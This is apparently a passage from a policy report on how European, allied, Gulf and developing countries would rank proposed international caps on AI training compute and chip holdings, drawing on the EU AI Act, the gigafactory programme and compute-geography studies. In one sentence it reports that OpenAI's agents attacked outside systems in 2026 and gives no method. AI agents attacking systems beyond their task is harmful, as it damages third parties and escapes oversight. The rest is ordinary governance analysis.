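The White House said Trump and Xi had agreed to call the technology "super intelligence", according to CBS News' *Trump and Xi agree to set up AI safety channel* (2026). ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reported no major breakthroughs and described China's one-page statement as light on details.

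An incident channel is easy for both governments to accept because neither has to count its chips, disclose a training run or admit an inspector. It could still help if an AI system from one country attacked computers in the other and the first government to find out quickly warned the other. But a government can use the channel without revealing how much compute it has.

The November meeting in Shenzhen added little on AI. According to Xinhua's account, *Xi meets Trump, calling for continued efforts to steer China-U.S. relations* (Xiong, 2026), Xi called for closer coordination against AI's security risks and for AI to remain under human control. Trump named "super intelligence" as an area for cooperation, alongside energy and farm products. The news aggregator BigGo Finance claimed an agreement in *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026), but Xinhua's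 account mentions no guardrails and does not say whether the November round of the dialogue took place. At the regional summit the same day, Trump opposed global rules that could constrain AI (EconoTimes, *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination*, 2026).

Xinhua's accounts of the two summits mention no limits on chips or training runs and no plan to exchange figures on either. The leaders also left their dispute over compute unsettled. *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger* (Ng, 2026) lists AI chips and export controls among the big remaining disputes. Analysts in CNA's *Warm embrace, fragile truce* (2026) expected the newest American chip restrictions to test the improved relations.

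## How Europe and other US allies would rank the caps

European governments would give up little under a high cap on training runs, because European companies carry out few of the runs it would stop. A freeze on chip holdings would hurt them more. The European Union (EU) is choosing companies to build its first very large public AI sites, and a freeze would leave those sites without chips. An equal ceiling on holdings would leave room for them, but it would also shrink the American data centres that European businesses rent. No European government appears to have publicly backed either kind of cap, so any ranking is an inference from European law, spending plans and trade.

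### A threshold that triggers duties

The EU's 2024 AI Act already has a rule about the size of training runs. Article 51 presumes that a general-purpose AI model has "high impact capabilities" if its training used more than 10²⁵ FLOP in total. The model then counts as posing "systemic risk" unless its developer persuades the European Commission otherwise. About 3,200 H100e could do that much training in 90 days. The Commission can also add an equally capable model trained with less computation to the category, and it can change the threshold.

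A developer whose model crosses the threshold must notify the Commission within two weeks, test the model, assess and reduce its risks, report serious incidents and protect the model from theft. The threshold does not prohibit larger models, so a company could train one a thousand times larger and still comply. The Act covers only models that companies offer in Europe, whereas a run cap would also apply to models that an American laboratory kept in-house.

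The Commission can, however, act against a finished model it considers too dangerous, and the size of the training run would not decide such a case. In September 2026, after OpenAI's agents had attacked outside systems, Commission spokesman Thomas Regnier said that in extreme cases the Commission could "restrict, withdraw or even recall AI models" (Cornelißen 2026, *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf*).

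These duties survived this year's changes to the Act. The AI Omnibus, an amendment that took effect on 27 July 2026, postpones the rules for many "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit assessment, but National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) warns companies not to read it as a broad pause. Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) notes that it also expands the enforcement role of the AI Office, the part of the Commission that supervises large models. The duties for those models had applied since August 2025 and became enforceable on 2 August 2026. Fines can reach 3% of a company's global turnover, Stan (2026) reports in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*. Three weeks after enforcement began, the AI Office sent developers its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for those whose models pose systemic risk, according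 to Mätzler in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*.

A treaty could borrow the EU's method of adding up the compute from every stage of a model's training, including later fine-tuning, so that a developer can't stay under the threshold by splitting the work into several runs. But the AI Office relies heavily on what developers declare. In November, three civil society groups wrote to EU leaders urging them to build the capacity to check those declarations, including those about compute use (summarised in Uuk 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Inspectors enforcing a run cap would need that capacity even more, since a developer over the limit would have a strong reason to lie.

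The threshold is only modest evidence that Europe would support a run cap, because an official who thinks a large model needs a safety report may not want to ban a larger one. Still, if European governments decided to limit AI, they would already have a unit of measurement, an office and a reporting duty for training runs. The Act has nothing similar for chip holdings.

### How much room Europe has under a run cap

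In the example, Europe has about 5 units of compute, or around 2 million H100e, compared with 72 units for the United States and 10 for China. A 90-day run on a tenth of Europe's chips would use about 6 × 10²⁶ FLOP, a fifth of a run cap set at 3 × 10²⁷. The cap would reduce the largest American run from about 14 times the size of the European one to about five times.

Even this overstates what a European developer could do today. Many of the chips in Europe belong to American companies, and no European company controls anything close to 200,000 H100e. France's Mistral, Europe's best-known developer of large models, could grow for years before reaching the cap.

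A cap of 10²⁴ FLOP would be much less welcome. It is a tenth of the AI Act's threshold, so it would ban training any new model large enough to be presumed to pose systemic risk under the Act. A European site with 100,000 H100e could finish the largest legal run in about seven hours. Governments could still use such a site for inference and research, but the EU is promoting these sites partly as places to train frontier models.

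### The gigafactories

The sites are called AI gigafactories, and the European High-Performance Computing Joint Undertaking (EuroHPC JU), the EU body behind Europe's shared supercomputers, invited bids to build up to seven of them on 30 July 2026. Open Future's *The EU has launched a call for tenders for AI Gigafactories* (2026) puts the minimum at 75,000 advanced AI chips for four sites and 100,000 for the other three. EuroHPC JU's *AI Gigafactories Info session* (2026), preliminary slides from June, measures the chips in H100 equivalents and divides the work into two phases. Eighteen member states have signed up to buy computing time together, according to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform, and Agence Europe lists which of them back each group of sites.

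| | Medium sites | Large sites | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number | Up to 4 | Up to 3 | Up to 7 |
| Minimum H100e, first phase | 25,000 each | 40,000 each | 220,000 |
| Minimum H100e, full size | 75,000 each | 100,000 each | 600,000 |
| EU money, first phase | €100 million each | €200 million each | €1 billion |
| EU money, second phase | €400 million each | €800 million each | €4 billion |
| Participating countries | Czech Republic, Denmark, Finland, France, Poland | Germany, Greece, Italy, Portugal, Spain | |

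The member states are supposed to match the EU's contribution, which would bring public spending to €10 billion, and the organisers hope for another €20 billion from private investors. Only the first €1 billion from the EU is firm. The rest depends on the EU budget that starts in 2028.

The timetable has already slipped. EuroHPC JU's *The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026) set a deadline of 12 November, with selection in early 2027 and the first operations within 18 months of selection. In October the Commission moved the deadline to 3 December after receiving no bids, according to Economía Digital's *Europa amplía el plazo para las gigafactorías de IA* (2026). The lack of bids is weak evidence about companies' interest, because the original deadline was still three weeks away and bidders often wait until the end. The deadline for the large sites passed on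 3 December. EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) now sets a deadline of 4 February 2027 for the medium sites, so that member states can finish approving their budgets.

At full size, the seven sites would have 1.5 units of compute. Each of the large ones would be about as big as Huawei's data centre at Horinger. Stan (2026), in *Europe opens bidding for seven AI ‘gigafactories’ in a €30bn bid*, reports that the seven sites together would more than double the EU's AI compute. That is true only if the EU now has less than 600,000 H100e. A 5% share of world compute implies about 2 million H100e for Europe, including Norway and the United Kingdom, so the comparison probably leaves out many private data centres.

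A freeze on chip holdings signed today would stop the EU's gigafactory programme before anyone had bought chips for it. The EU could then fill the gigafactories only by moving chips from other sites, and they would need 600,000 H100e, or 30% of Europe's total. A freeze at the end of 2028 might allow the 220,000 chips of the first phase, if the sites open on time. European negotiators would therefore want a late starting date or an exemption for projects already under contract. An exemption would be hard to confine to Europe, since American companies have far more chips on order.

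An equal ceiling of 20 units would not affect the gigafactories. With 5 units, Europe could add 15 more, or 6 million H100e, ten times the programme's full size. Europe might fill the sites cheaply if the treaty let American companies sell the chips they had to give up.

The size of that room depends on who counts as a party. If each of the 27 EU members had its own ceiling of 20 units, the EU could hold 540, more than five times the present world total. Washington and Beijing would surely insist on one ceiling for the whole EU. The members would then have to divide it among themselves, and a single gigafactory could span several of them. For example, Nokia and four other companies plan to bid for a gigafactory with sites in Finland (Oulu), Estonia (Iru), Latvia (Valmiera) and Sweden (Stan, 2026, *Five firms team up to bid for a Nordic-Baltic AI gigafactory*).

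### Europe's share by 2031

Private companies will decide most of Europe's data-centre growth. Europe 2031 forecasts that European data centres will grow from 2 gigawatts (GW) at the end of 2026 to almost 21 GW in 2031. Its default forecast assumes that companies finish most of the projects they have announced and that European policy becomes no more ambitious. It also assumes that global compute, measured in gigawatts, now grows about 2.2-fold a year, and that this growth will slow to 1.25-fold by 2031 as chipmakers run short of manufacturing equipment. The world would then have about 370 GW.

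Europe's share would peak in 2028 and then fall back to about its present level. A freeze today would therefore leave Europe with a smaller share in 2028 than it would otherwise have had, but almost the same share by 2031, though with only a tenth of the compute. The drop after 2028 may partly result from counting only announced projects. Companies seldom announce a data centre four or five years before it opens, so the count will tend to miss those that open last. Europe 2031 notes that its list may omit plans that are not yet public and include sites that never open.

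Europe 2031 also describes a more ambitious policy that would give Europe 15% of world compute by 2031, with most of the extra sites opening in 2030 and 2031. The United States would have about 60%, or four times Europe's share, down from 14 times. The 15% figure is a goal in a scenario written to promote such a policy, and the slow start of the gigafactories suggests it will be hard to reach. But a government that believed it could reach 15% would see a freeze at 5% as a heavy loss.

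Even under the default forecast, Europe would eventually reach an equal ceiling. At the end of 2025, the world's AI data centres used roughly 1.5 kilowatts for each H100e, so the 21 GW in that forecast would run at least 14 million H100e, and more with newer chips. A ceiling of 20 units is 8 million H100e. Europe would reach it before 2031 and then have to stop building. American companies would already have cut their stock by nearly three-quarters, and European businesses that rent American compute could face higher prices as soon as the ceiling took effect.

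### American data centres on European soil

Under a holdings cap, the chips that Amazon, Google or Microsoft keep in Europe must count toward some state's limit. Suppose American companies own 3 of Europe's 5 units. That split is illustrative, but a large share is plausible because American companies own most of the world's AI compute.

| Counting rule | United States | Europe | US-to-Europe ratio | European room under a ceiling of 20 |
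|---|---|---|---|---|
| By territory | 72 | 5 | 14 | 15 |
| By owner | 75 | 2 | 38 | 18 |

Europe would prefer different counting rules under different caps. In a freeze, counting chips by territory would give it an allowance of 5 units instead of 2. But European and American companies' chips in Europe would already fill that allowance, so a European company that wanted more would have to persuade an American one to remove some. European governments might press American companies to leave.

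Under an equal ceiling, counting by owner would suit Europe better than counting by territory. If the treaty counted by territory, American companies could fill Europe's allowance by shipping 15 of their surplus units there. Europe would then have 20 units on its soil, but American companies would decide who used 18 of them.

The gigafactories could be hard to classify under either rule. According to EuroHPC JU's slides, a company under EU control must lead each project, and the site must be safe from interference by foreign law. Yet a large American cloud company may be an anchor customer and keep "operational autonomy" over the capacity it uses. If such a customer used 40,000 of a site's 100,000 chips, a treaty that counted chips by user would count those as American. The US government might then want to send inspectors to a site that the EU had meant to shield from American law.

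### London, Paris and Brussels

The Commission would have the most influence over an EU position on a cap on training runs, because its AI Office already supervises large models. The member states would have more say over a cap on chip holdings, since they control land, power supplies and half of the public money for the gigafactories.

France would probably resist a freeze more than any other European country. Europe 2031 projects that France will host 37% of European compute in 2031, or nearly 8 GW, about four times what all of Europe will have at the end of 2026. France would also worry about an EU-wide ceiling of 20 units, because French sites alone might need 13 of them, and Germany, Portugal and the Nordic countries would want their share. A high cap on training runs would restrict neither these plans nor Mistral.

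The United Kingdom is outside the EU, so the AI Act binds British companies only when they offer models in the EU. The government said in 2025 that it would expand its small public computing programme twentyfold by 2030, and a freeze would stop that expansion too. The country's largest AI developer, Google DeepMind, is based in London but belongs to an American company and uses that company's chips. A run cap would limit DeepMind's largest models, while an equal ceiling would reduce the chips available for all its work.

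British policy has paid particular attention to the danger of losing control of AI, a concern that would favour a cap on training runs. Chatham House's *How the UK should push for safer AI* (2026) argues that Britain can use its G20 presidency to lead on global guardrails against that danger, and that the plan needs American and Chinese support. Britain would find it hard to press the United States for an equal ceiling while asking for its support on guardrails.

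### The allies that make the chips

Nvidia designs its chips in the United States, but other countries make them. Taiwan's TSMC produces and packages nearly all advanced AI chips. Two South Korean companies, SK Hynix and Samsung, make most of the high-bandwidth memory, and Japanese companies supply chipmaking tools and materials. The Dutch company ASML is the only maker of extreme-ultraviolet (EUV) machines, which Chinese factories can't buy.

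A freeze would remove most of the AI business of suppliers such as TSMC and ASML. If companies could buy only replacements for worn-out chips, demand would fall by more than 90% in the first two years. The drop would reach ASML later than TSMC but might last longer. Europe 2031 estimates that the world's EUV machines could produce 780 to 870 GW of AI compute between 2026 and 2031 if they made nothing else. The 340 GW of new compute it forecasts would use about 40% of that capacity. Without that new compute, chipmakers would have spare EUV machines for years and little reason to buy more.

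Like Nvidia, these suppliers would lose less under an equal ceiling if American companies had to destroy their surplus chips. They would probably accept a cap on training runs more readily than any cap on chip holdings.

But a holdings cap would also give these countries great influence, because chips are easier to count as they leave the factory than to find afterwards. Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, notes that many steps in making AI chips depend on one to three companies worldwide. By comparison, each of the goods that nuclear exporters jointly control has between six and 59 manufacturers. If the Netherlands or South Korea refused to join a treaty, its members would struggle to track new chips. Either country could therefore demand compensation or an early expiry date.

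Their other interests differ. South Korea has announced 4 GW of its own data centres, so a freeze would hurt it as a buyer as well as a seller. The Netherlands could use ASML to bargain for more American chips, as Europe 2031's ambitious case assumes Europe does with its place in the supply chain. The Dutch government could not easily use the same influence to get both extra chips and a treaty that limits them.

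Taiwan has a further reason to fear a holdings cap. Its factories give other countries a strong interest in defending it, and a long freeze would weaken that interest. Taiwan also could not sign as an ordinary party, because most governments do not recognise it as a state and China would object. The International Atomic Energy Agency works around this problem by inspecting Taiwanese nuclear facilities under an arrangement that includes the United States. Beijing would have to tolerate a similar arrangement for the most important chip factories in the world.

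The table gives inferred rankings of the same options as the American and Chinese tables, where 1 is best. It treats the EU as one party under the equal ceiling. The two rows for the Commission differ because officials who want independence from American technology would value a smaller American chip stock, while those who depend on American services would fear it.

| Party | No agreement | Ratio cap on China | Run cap | Freeze | Equal ceiling | Firmest public evidence |
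|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Commission, if it relies on American services | 3 | 2 | 1 | 5 | 4 | AI Act threshold, gigafactory tender |
| Commission, if it wants independence | 3 | 4 | 2 | 5 | 1 | The same |
| France and the Netherlands | 2 | 3 | 1 | 5 | 4 | French backing for a gigafactory, little from the Dutch |
| United Kingdom | 3 | 2 | 1 | 4 | 5 | Very little |
| Taiwan, South Korea and Japan | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Very little |

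Almost all of these countries would rank the freeze last because it would keep their chip holdings small and cut their exports. The order of the middle options is much less certain.

### Whether middle powers would bargain together

American decisions in 2026 gave allies a reason to cooperate. In June, a US export order forced Anthropic to suspend its two most advanced models. Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, compared the danger of relying on a few such models to the links between banks that spread the 2008 financial crisis, according to The Next Web's *Canada’s Carney compares Anthropic shutdown to 2008 financial crisis*. Presenting Canada's AI strategy that month, he said the country was too dependent on foreign suppliers and that others could use AI platforms against Canadians (AP, 2026).

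Chatham House's *Can the UK drive middle power coordination on AI?* (2026) finds that middle powers increasingly see a need to work together, and calls for Britain to help. Canada has proposed an international Technology Stability Board for AI, and the civil society groups behind the November letter want the EU to support it. The Commission is also seeking a global AI pact through the G7, the G20 and the United Nations. Uuk, citing the Financial Times, writes that the Commission hopes the Democrats' gains in Congress will make agreement more likely.

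None of these governments appears to have attached a cap on chips or training runs to its proposal. The Canadian board's name recalls the Financial Stability Board, which Carney once chaired. That body coordinates national regulators but has no power over them. A board on the same model could recommend a common reporting threshold for large training runs, like the one the EU already has, but it could not force the United States to give up chips.

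Belfield's older proposal shows how allies might accept rules on training runs in exchange for hardware. Countries would regulate developers above a compute threshold, an international agency would certify their rules, and only certified countries could import advanced chips. The plan caps neither training runs nor chip holdings, so a certified country could buy as many chips as it liked. It would suit Europe, which already regulates developers above a compute threshold and wants more chips. But the plan builds on American export controls, so it would leave Washington with much of the power Carney complains about.

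If the middle powers did bargain together over caps, they would do better to insist on being counted as separate parties under a holdings cap. All countries other than the United States and China hold 18 units between them. Under an equal ceiling of 20 units per party, they could add only 2 if counted as one party, little more than the gigafactories alone would use, whereas each could hold 20 if counted separately. A run cap creates no such problem, because even if they pooled all their compute and put a tenth of it into one 90-day run, they would reach about 2.2 × 10²⁷ FLOP, below a cap of 3 × 10²⁷.

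## How the Global South and the Gulf states would rank the caps

A high cap on training runs would restrict almost no developing country today. A 90-day run of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP takes about 970,000 H100e, and no country in the Global South or the Gulf is known to have that many in one place. A freeze on chip holdings would keep most of these countries near zero chips. An equal ceiling of 20 units would let them keep the chips they have but would not provide any more.

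Their rankings still differ because they have different plans for chips. The United Arab Emirates (UAE), Saudi Arabia and India plan to buy very large numbers of them. Malaysia mostly hosts chips that foreign companies own or use. Most other developing countries have hardly any chips and no prospect of getting many. None of these governments appears to have said publicly which cap it would prefer, so their rankings have to be inferred from their plans and their statements about access to compute.

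### Which countries have AI chips on their soil

*Compute North vs. Compute South*, by Lehdonvirta, Wú and Hawkins, contains the best-known map of the world's AI chips. Big cloud providers group their data centres into "cloud regions", and a customer chooses a region when renting a chip. In October 2023 the researchers checked the websites and customer interfaces of three American and three Chinese providers to see which of five Nvidia chip models each region offered. They also interviewed ten experts. They found 187 regions in 39 countries, and 101 of those regions, in 30 countries, offered at least one of the five models.

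| Category | Chips on offer | Countries | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States and China | 2020 or newer, plus older ones | 2 | 22 and 27 regions with AI chips |
| Compute North | 2020 or newer, good enough to train large models | 15 | Japan, France, India |
| Compute South | Only a 2017 model, adequate for inference | 13 | Malaysia, Saudi Arabia, Brazil |
| Compute Desert | None | All others | UAE, Qatar, most of Africa |

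Later writers sometimes use these names differently. *Token Taxes Can Mitigate AI's Economic Risks* (Irwin, Wu and Barez, 2026) describes the Compute South as countries that must rent chips from the Compute North. In the original study, the Compute South has old chips on its territory, and only the Compute Desert depends entirely on chips abroad. The difference matters for a holdings cap because a country with old chips has chips to declare and, if the treaty allows replacements, can upgrade them.

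The census counted regions rather than chips, so a region with a few hundred chips counted as much as one with tens of thousands, which is how China came out ahead of the United States. The census also left out Google's own chips and all private clusters. The OECD's *The geography of AI compute* uses the same method and names the missing chip counts as its main limitation.

A later Oxford count added three European providers. It found AI chips in 132 regions across 33 countries, according to ITPro's *So much for data sovereignty*, and 24 of those countries had chips suitable for training. Brazil was the only country in South America with any, and South Africa the only one in Africa. In 2023, Argentina, Chile and Peru each had one region with the 2017 chip. The two counts covered different providers, so they don't measure growth precisely, but there is little sign that AI chips are spreading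 to poorer countries.

Lehdonvirta and colleagues offer two explanations for the concentration. One is that new chips reach the United States first. If so, other countries will get them eventually, and a freeze would stop those chips from arriving. The other, argued by one of the experts, is that few customers do groundbreaking AI development, so providers gain by putting their best chips in a few very large sites. In that case many countries would have got few chips anyway, and a freeze would deprive them of less than it seems to.

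The 2023 map also doesn't show who runs the data centres. *How Sovereign Is Sovereign Compute?* (Richardson, Yi and colleagues, 2026) covers 775 existing and planned data centre projects outside the United States, with data up to the third quarter of 2024. American companies operated 18% of the projects but 48% of the total by investment value, used as a stand-in for compute. Among projects described as for AI, the American share of value was 56%. Chinese companies operated 5% of the total value, though the true share is probably higher because China publishes little about its projects. Another 36% of the value had no identifiable operator.

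### The Gulf states and India

The UAE has the most ambitious plan. G42, an Abu Dhabi technology company, is to build a 5-gigawatt (GW) campus and run it with several American companies, according to an American government announcement quoted in Epoch AI's data on AI supercomputers. The first part is a 1 GW cluster called Stargate UAE. Its first 200 megawatts (MW) were expected to start operating in 2026, according to EconoTimes' *G42 Chief Says UAE Aims to Export AI Services* (2026).

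At the world average of 1.5 kilowatts per H100e at the end of 2025, 200 MW would run about 130,000 H100e, or a third of a unit. The whole campus would run 3.3 million, or 8 units, and more with newer chips. Other Emirati projects are much smaller. CairoScene's *Abu Dhabi's Aleria Deploys 16,000 Nvidia Chips to Boost Sovereign AI* (2026) describes one.

A freeze at the end of 2026 would stop the campus at 4% of its planned power, or less if the first stage is late. A run cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would barely affect it, because a 90-day run on the whole finished Stargate cluster would use about 2 × 10²⁷. The UAE might still lose some business under the cap, because American developers who couldn't train anything larger would have less need for a 5 GW site. But G42's chief executive has talked about exporting AI services, and providing those mostly requires inference.

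The UAE gets its chips with Washington's permission. In July 2026, after the UAE had helped the American military campaign in the Middle East, the United States cleared it to buy advanced chips in large numbers, which it had sought for years (ServerNews' *США разрешили ОАЭ массовые закупки передовых ИИ-чипов* (2026), citing the Wall Street Journal). Washington gave this permission as a reward and can withdraw it, so the UAE would value a treaty right to buy chips, but none of the caps creates one. An equal ceiling would let the UAE hold 20 units, but American export controls could still stop it from buying them.

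The starting date of a freeze would matter a great deal in the Gulf. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) ranks the United States and the UAE highest among countries for data centres. In its model, getting a site running quickly matters more than cheap electricity, and a year's delay costs a 100 MW American site more than $500 million over its life. If governments announced a freeze a year ahead, fast builders such as the UAE could install many more chips before it began.

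War and limited electricity could both slow data centre expansion in the Gulf. At full capacity, the Abu Dhabi campus could use power equal to a quarter of the UAE's current demand (Zanon (2026), in *UAE's AI power advantage faces its biggest test yet*). In April, Epoch AI judged that a long crisis in the Strait of Hormuz could slow data centre expansion and disrupt Gulf investment in AI. An Nvidia executive said in October that the company's plans for the region had not changed (Combs (2026), in *AI plans 'have not changed' in Middle East despite Iran conflict*), but Nvidia has a commercial interest in selling chips there. The Gulf states would want a freeze to start later if the delays were longer.

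Saudi Arabia has announced 3.5 GW, or nearly 6 units. Its main AI company, Humain, owned by the kingdom's sovereign wealth fund, is building in smaller steps. The National's *Saudi Arabia's Humain expands Nvidia deal with 84MW AI computing plan* (2026) reports that 50 MW of Humain's latest 84 MW is for an unnamed American customer. The 84 MW would run about 56,000 H100e. If a treaty counted chips by user, 60% of these would count as American, although a Saudi state company had paid for them.

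India's announced projects come to 5 GW, the same as the UAE's, but India has different reasons for its ranking. It was the only country from the Global South in the Compute North, and Richardson and colleagues list it among the countries with large projects that had no identifiable American or Chinese operator. A freeze would fix India's position below that of China, its stronger neighbor and rival, as well as below America's. An equal ceiling would give all three the same limit, which would appeal to a government that has long refused to join the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty because it gives some states more rights than others. India could add another 12 units beyond its announced projects before reaching the ceiling.

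A ratio cap on China would slow India's rival while leaving India free to build. Based on its interests alone, India should prefer such a cap to no agreement. But the cap would be awkward to defend in New Delhi, because India objects to this kind of unequal rule elsewhere.

### Countries that host other people's chips

Malaysia's interests depend on how the treaty counts chips. In 2023 it had a single cloud region with AI chips, and all of those chips were a 2017 model. It has since become an important source of rented compute for Chinese companies, and Europe 2031 lists it among the countries where companies plan sites of several hundred megawatts. A 300 MW site would run about 200,000 H100e, or half a unit. Reliable national totals are hard to find, so the earlier example of 6 units in Malaysia, all owned by American companies, is still useful.

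If a freeze counted chips by territory, Malaysia would have an allowance of 6 units. The chips' American owners could not move them home without exceeding the American limit, so Malaysia could tax the chips more heavily with little risk of losing them. If the freeze counted chips by owner, Malaysia's allowance would be zero, and the owners could move all 6 units to Texas without changing the American total.

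The counting rule matters even more under an equal ceiling. If the ceiling counted chips by territory, Malaysia would have room for 14 of the 52 surplus American units. Running them would take more than 8 GW of electricity, so Malaysia couldn't take them all quickly, but its data centre industry would benefit greatly. If the ceiling counted chips by owner, American companies would have to cut their worldwide holdings from 78 units to 20, and Washington would probably press them to close foreign sites first.

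Not every country with room would attract these chips. *Cheap Energy Might Not Be Enough* (Lokshin 2026), a World Bank working paper, models trade in compute among 85 countries. Hardware makes up most of the cost and has a world price, so the cost of producing compute differs by only 12% to 20% between countries. Cheap power is therefore a limited advantage, and weak data laws, expensive finance or poor relations with the customer's government can cancel it out. If a ceiling forced chips to move, the move would probably favour countries that American companies already trust.

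A freeze by territory would also require Malaysia to establish how many chips it has. If it relied on import records, its declaration would include chips that smugglers had since taken to China. The gap that Juniewicz found in the trade statistics would amount to around 170,000 H100e, almost half a unit. Including those chips would give Malaysia a larger allowance than its actual holdings justified, while excluding them would confirm how many had gone missing.

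Hosts have also seen how quickly Washington can change their business. The November rule against remote access tightened restrictions on Malaysia, Singapore, Indonesia and Thailand, as CNA's *Why is the US targeting Southeast Asia* (2026) explains. According to Eco-Business' *The US-China AI chip war*, governments in the region have to decide whether to build on American or Chinese technology and how to stop restricted chips from being diverted. A ratio cap on China would make the diversion problem permanent. Inspectors would want to know who was using every large site in Southeast Asia, because China could easily exceed its limit by renting chips there.

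### Countries with almost no chips

As of June 2025, low-income countries had less than 0.1% of the world's capacity in co-location data centres, where companies rent space for their own servers, according to the World Bank. Lower-middle-income countries, a group that includes India, had 5%. If AI chips follow the same pattern, all low-income countries together have less than 40,000 H100e, compared with about 300,000 in SpaceX's Colossus 1 alone. Their real total is probably much lower, because most co-location sites hold ordinary servers.

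A run cap at 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP would not restrict these countries, and would bring them few inspections, because they have no sites large enough to break it. It would also give them some protection from very large models built elsewhere. The cap could still harm them indirectly, since poor countries would also have to wait for any better medicines or cheaper teaching that larger models would have brought.

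A low run cap could burden even countries with few chips. Scher and colleagues propose a cap of 10²⁴ FLOP and would also forbid anyone to keep more than 16 H100e together outside a monitored site. Eight chips as fast as Google's TPUv7 amount to about 18 H100e, so a university with one server of eight such chips would need international monitoring. American universities would face the same rule, but a country with only one such server would have to set up a whole monitoring system for it.

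*The LLM Mirage* (Gupta and Reddie, 2026) argues that rules based on compute already work against the Global South. It says rich countries define safety by the risks of the largest models and then make chips scarce, which poorer countries experience as "enforced technological underdevelopment". One example is the abandoned AI Diffusion Rule, which would have given many countries chip quotas. The paper also argues that these rules miss the dangers people in poorer countries face, such as imported surveillance systems that need very little compute. To show that small systems can be dangerous, it cites the Ukrainian military's use of models about a thousand times smaller than the smallest large language models.

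The argument is strong against a freeze or a low run cap. It is much weaker against a cap of 3 × 10²⁷ FLOP, since a country would need more than twenty times the chips of all low-income countries combined before the cap constrained it. But Gupta and Reddie's point about the benefits holds even at that level. A run cap would not stop a police force from buying a small face-recognition model, so a government worried mainly about such systems would see less value in the treaty.

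The table gives inferred rankings on the same terms as the earlier tables, with 1 as the best. It counts chips by owner except where noted.

| Group | No agreement | Ratio cap on China | Run cap | Freeze | Equal ceiling | Firmest public evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UAE and Saudi Arabia | 1 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 4 | Campus plans, chip purchases |
| India | 4 | 3 | 2 | 5 | 1 | Building plans, stance on nuclear treaties |
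| Malaysia, chips counted by territory | 2 | 4 | 3 | 5 | 1 | Planned sites |
| Malaysia, chips counted by owner | 1 | 3 | 2 | 4 | 5 | The same |
| Countries with almost no chips | 2 | 4 | 1 | 5 | 3 | Calls for access to compute |

The order of the run cap and the ratio cap for the Gulf states is close to a guess. An equal ceiling ranks third for countries with almost no chips because many of them rent American compute, which would become scarcer unless the surplus chips went to other providers. They might well vote for the ceiling at the United Nations anyway, because it sounds fair and they would not have to give up any chips.

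### What these countries have asked for

In public statements, Global South countries mostly ask for more compute. The AI Impact Summit, held in New Delhi in February 2026, was the first global AI summit in the series to meet in a developing country, and one of its working groups dealt with "democratising" AI resources. The African Union's 2024 continental strategy on AI treats the lack of computing infrastructure as an obstacle to remove. The G77, the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations, rejected "technological monopolies" at its 2023 summit in Havana.

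In 2024 more than 140 countries co-sponsored a Chinese resolution at the United Nations on helping developing countries build their AI capacity. The following year the General Assembly created a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every member state. In July 2025 China's premier, Li Qiang, proposed a world AI cooperation organisation and warned that AI could become an "exclusive game" for a few countries and companies.

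These statements would be hard to reconcile with support for a freeze, which would make the present distribution of chips permanent. They provide little evidence about the rest of the ranking, because a government can ask for more compute and still accept a run cap, an equal ceiling or no agreement at all. Delegates can also sign a call for fair access without having to choose between that and anything else.

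National AI strategies are not a much better guide. Liu and Turobov compared 117 policy documents with countries' places in the AI supply chain. They found that the policies tend to name familiar end products, such as language models and large investments, and omit the materials, packaging and networking equipment behind them. A government that has not listed these dependencies may not yet know which cap would hurt it.

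### Competition for partner countries

The United States and China are both recruiting these countries, which may affect their votes more than the caps themselves do. In August 2026, Reuters reported on a draft State Department letter that would tell dozens of countries they could not join an American-led AI coalition if they also signed up to China's AI framework. The final wording may have been different. *US AI take-sides push risks tech split* (Qi and Yin, 2026), published in the Chinese state newspaper Global Times, relays the report and cites observers who call the demand coercive and present China's initiatives as open to all.

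A country that wants American chips would take a risk by supporting a cap that the US government strongly opposes. The UAE waited years for its chips and could lose the next delivery, so it would probably not argue for an equal ceiling even if it stood to gain from one. Countries that rely on Chinese companies would take a similar risk by supporting a cap that China opposes. In Richardson and colleagues' data, Chinese firms were the only identified operators by value, foreign or domestic, in eight countries, and their business was concentrated in South Asia and Africa, including Ghana, Zambia and Senegal. American firms were the only identified operators by value in 26 countries.

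China has less hardware to offer. Huawei's expected output for 2026 is about 2 units, and Chinese buyers want all of it. But China can offer models that anyone may download, and it can publicly support an equal ceiling without giving anything up. That could win it many votes at the United Nations from countries that still buy their chips from American companies.

### Whether access matters more than either cap

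Many of these governments may not care much about caps. A health ministry that wants an AI system to read X-rays needs a cheap and reliable service, and the chips can be in another country. The World Bank calls compute "highly tradable across borders" and advises governments to compare the costs and benefits before promoting data centres at home. CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, finds that adopting AI quickly can matter more than controlling it for countries behind the frontier. Brookings (2026) recommends "managed interdependence", in which countries spread their purchases over several suppliers and insist on technical standards that let them switch.

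This is a good reason to doubt the fine distinctions in the table. A minister who thinks this way might trade a vote on either cap for discounted computing time, or for a seat on the body that runs the treaty.

But the price of access depends on which cap is chosen. Suppose the world's spending on rented compute doubles in a year. If the stock of chips keeps growing 3.3-fold a year, the price of an hour on an H100e falls by about 40%. If a freeze keeps the stock constant, the price doubles, and the health ministry pays more than three times what it would have paid without the treaty. Better replacement chips would reduce the increase a little. A high run cap would not raise the price this way, because the stock could keep growing.

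Scarcity would also leave poor customers with less bargaining power. A discussion at Duke University identified the loss of such power over price and access as one of the main risks for countries that rely on others' infrastructure. Under a freeze, chip owners could sell all their computing time to customers in rich countries, so they would have little reason to accept a small country's conditions.

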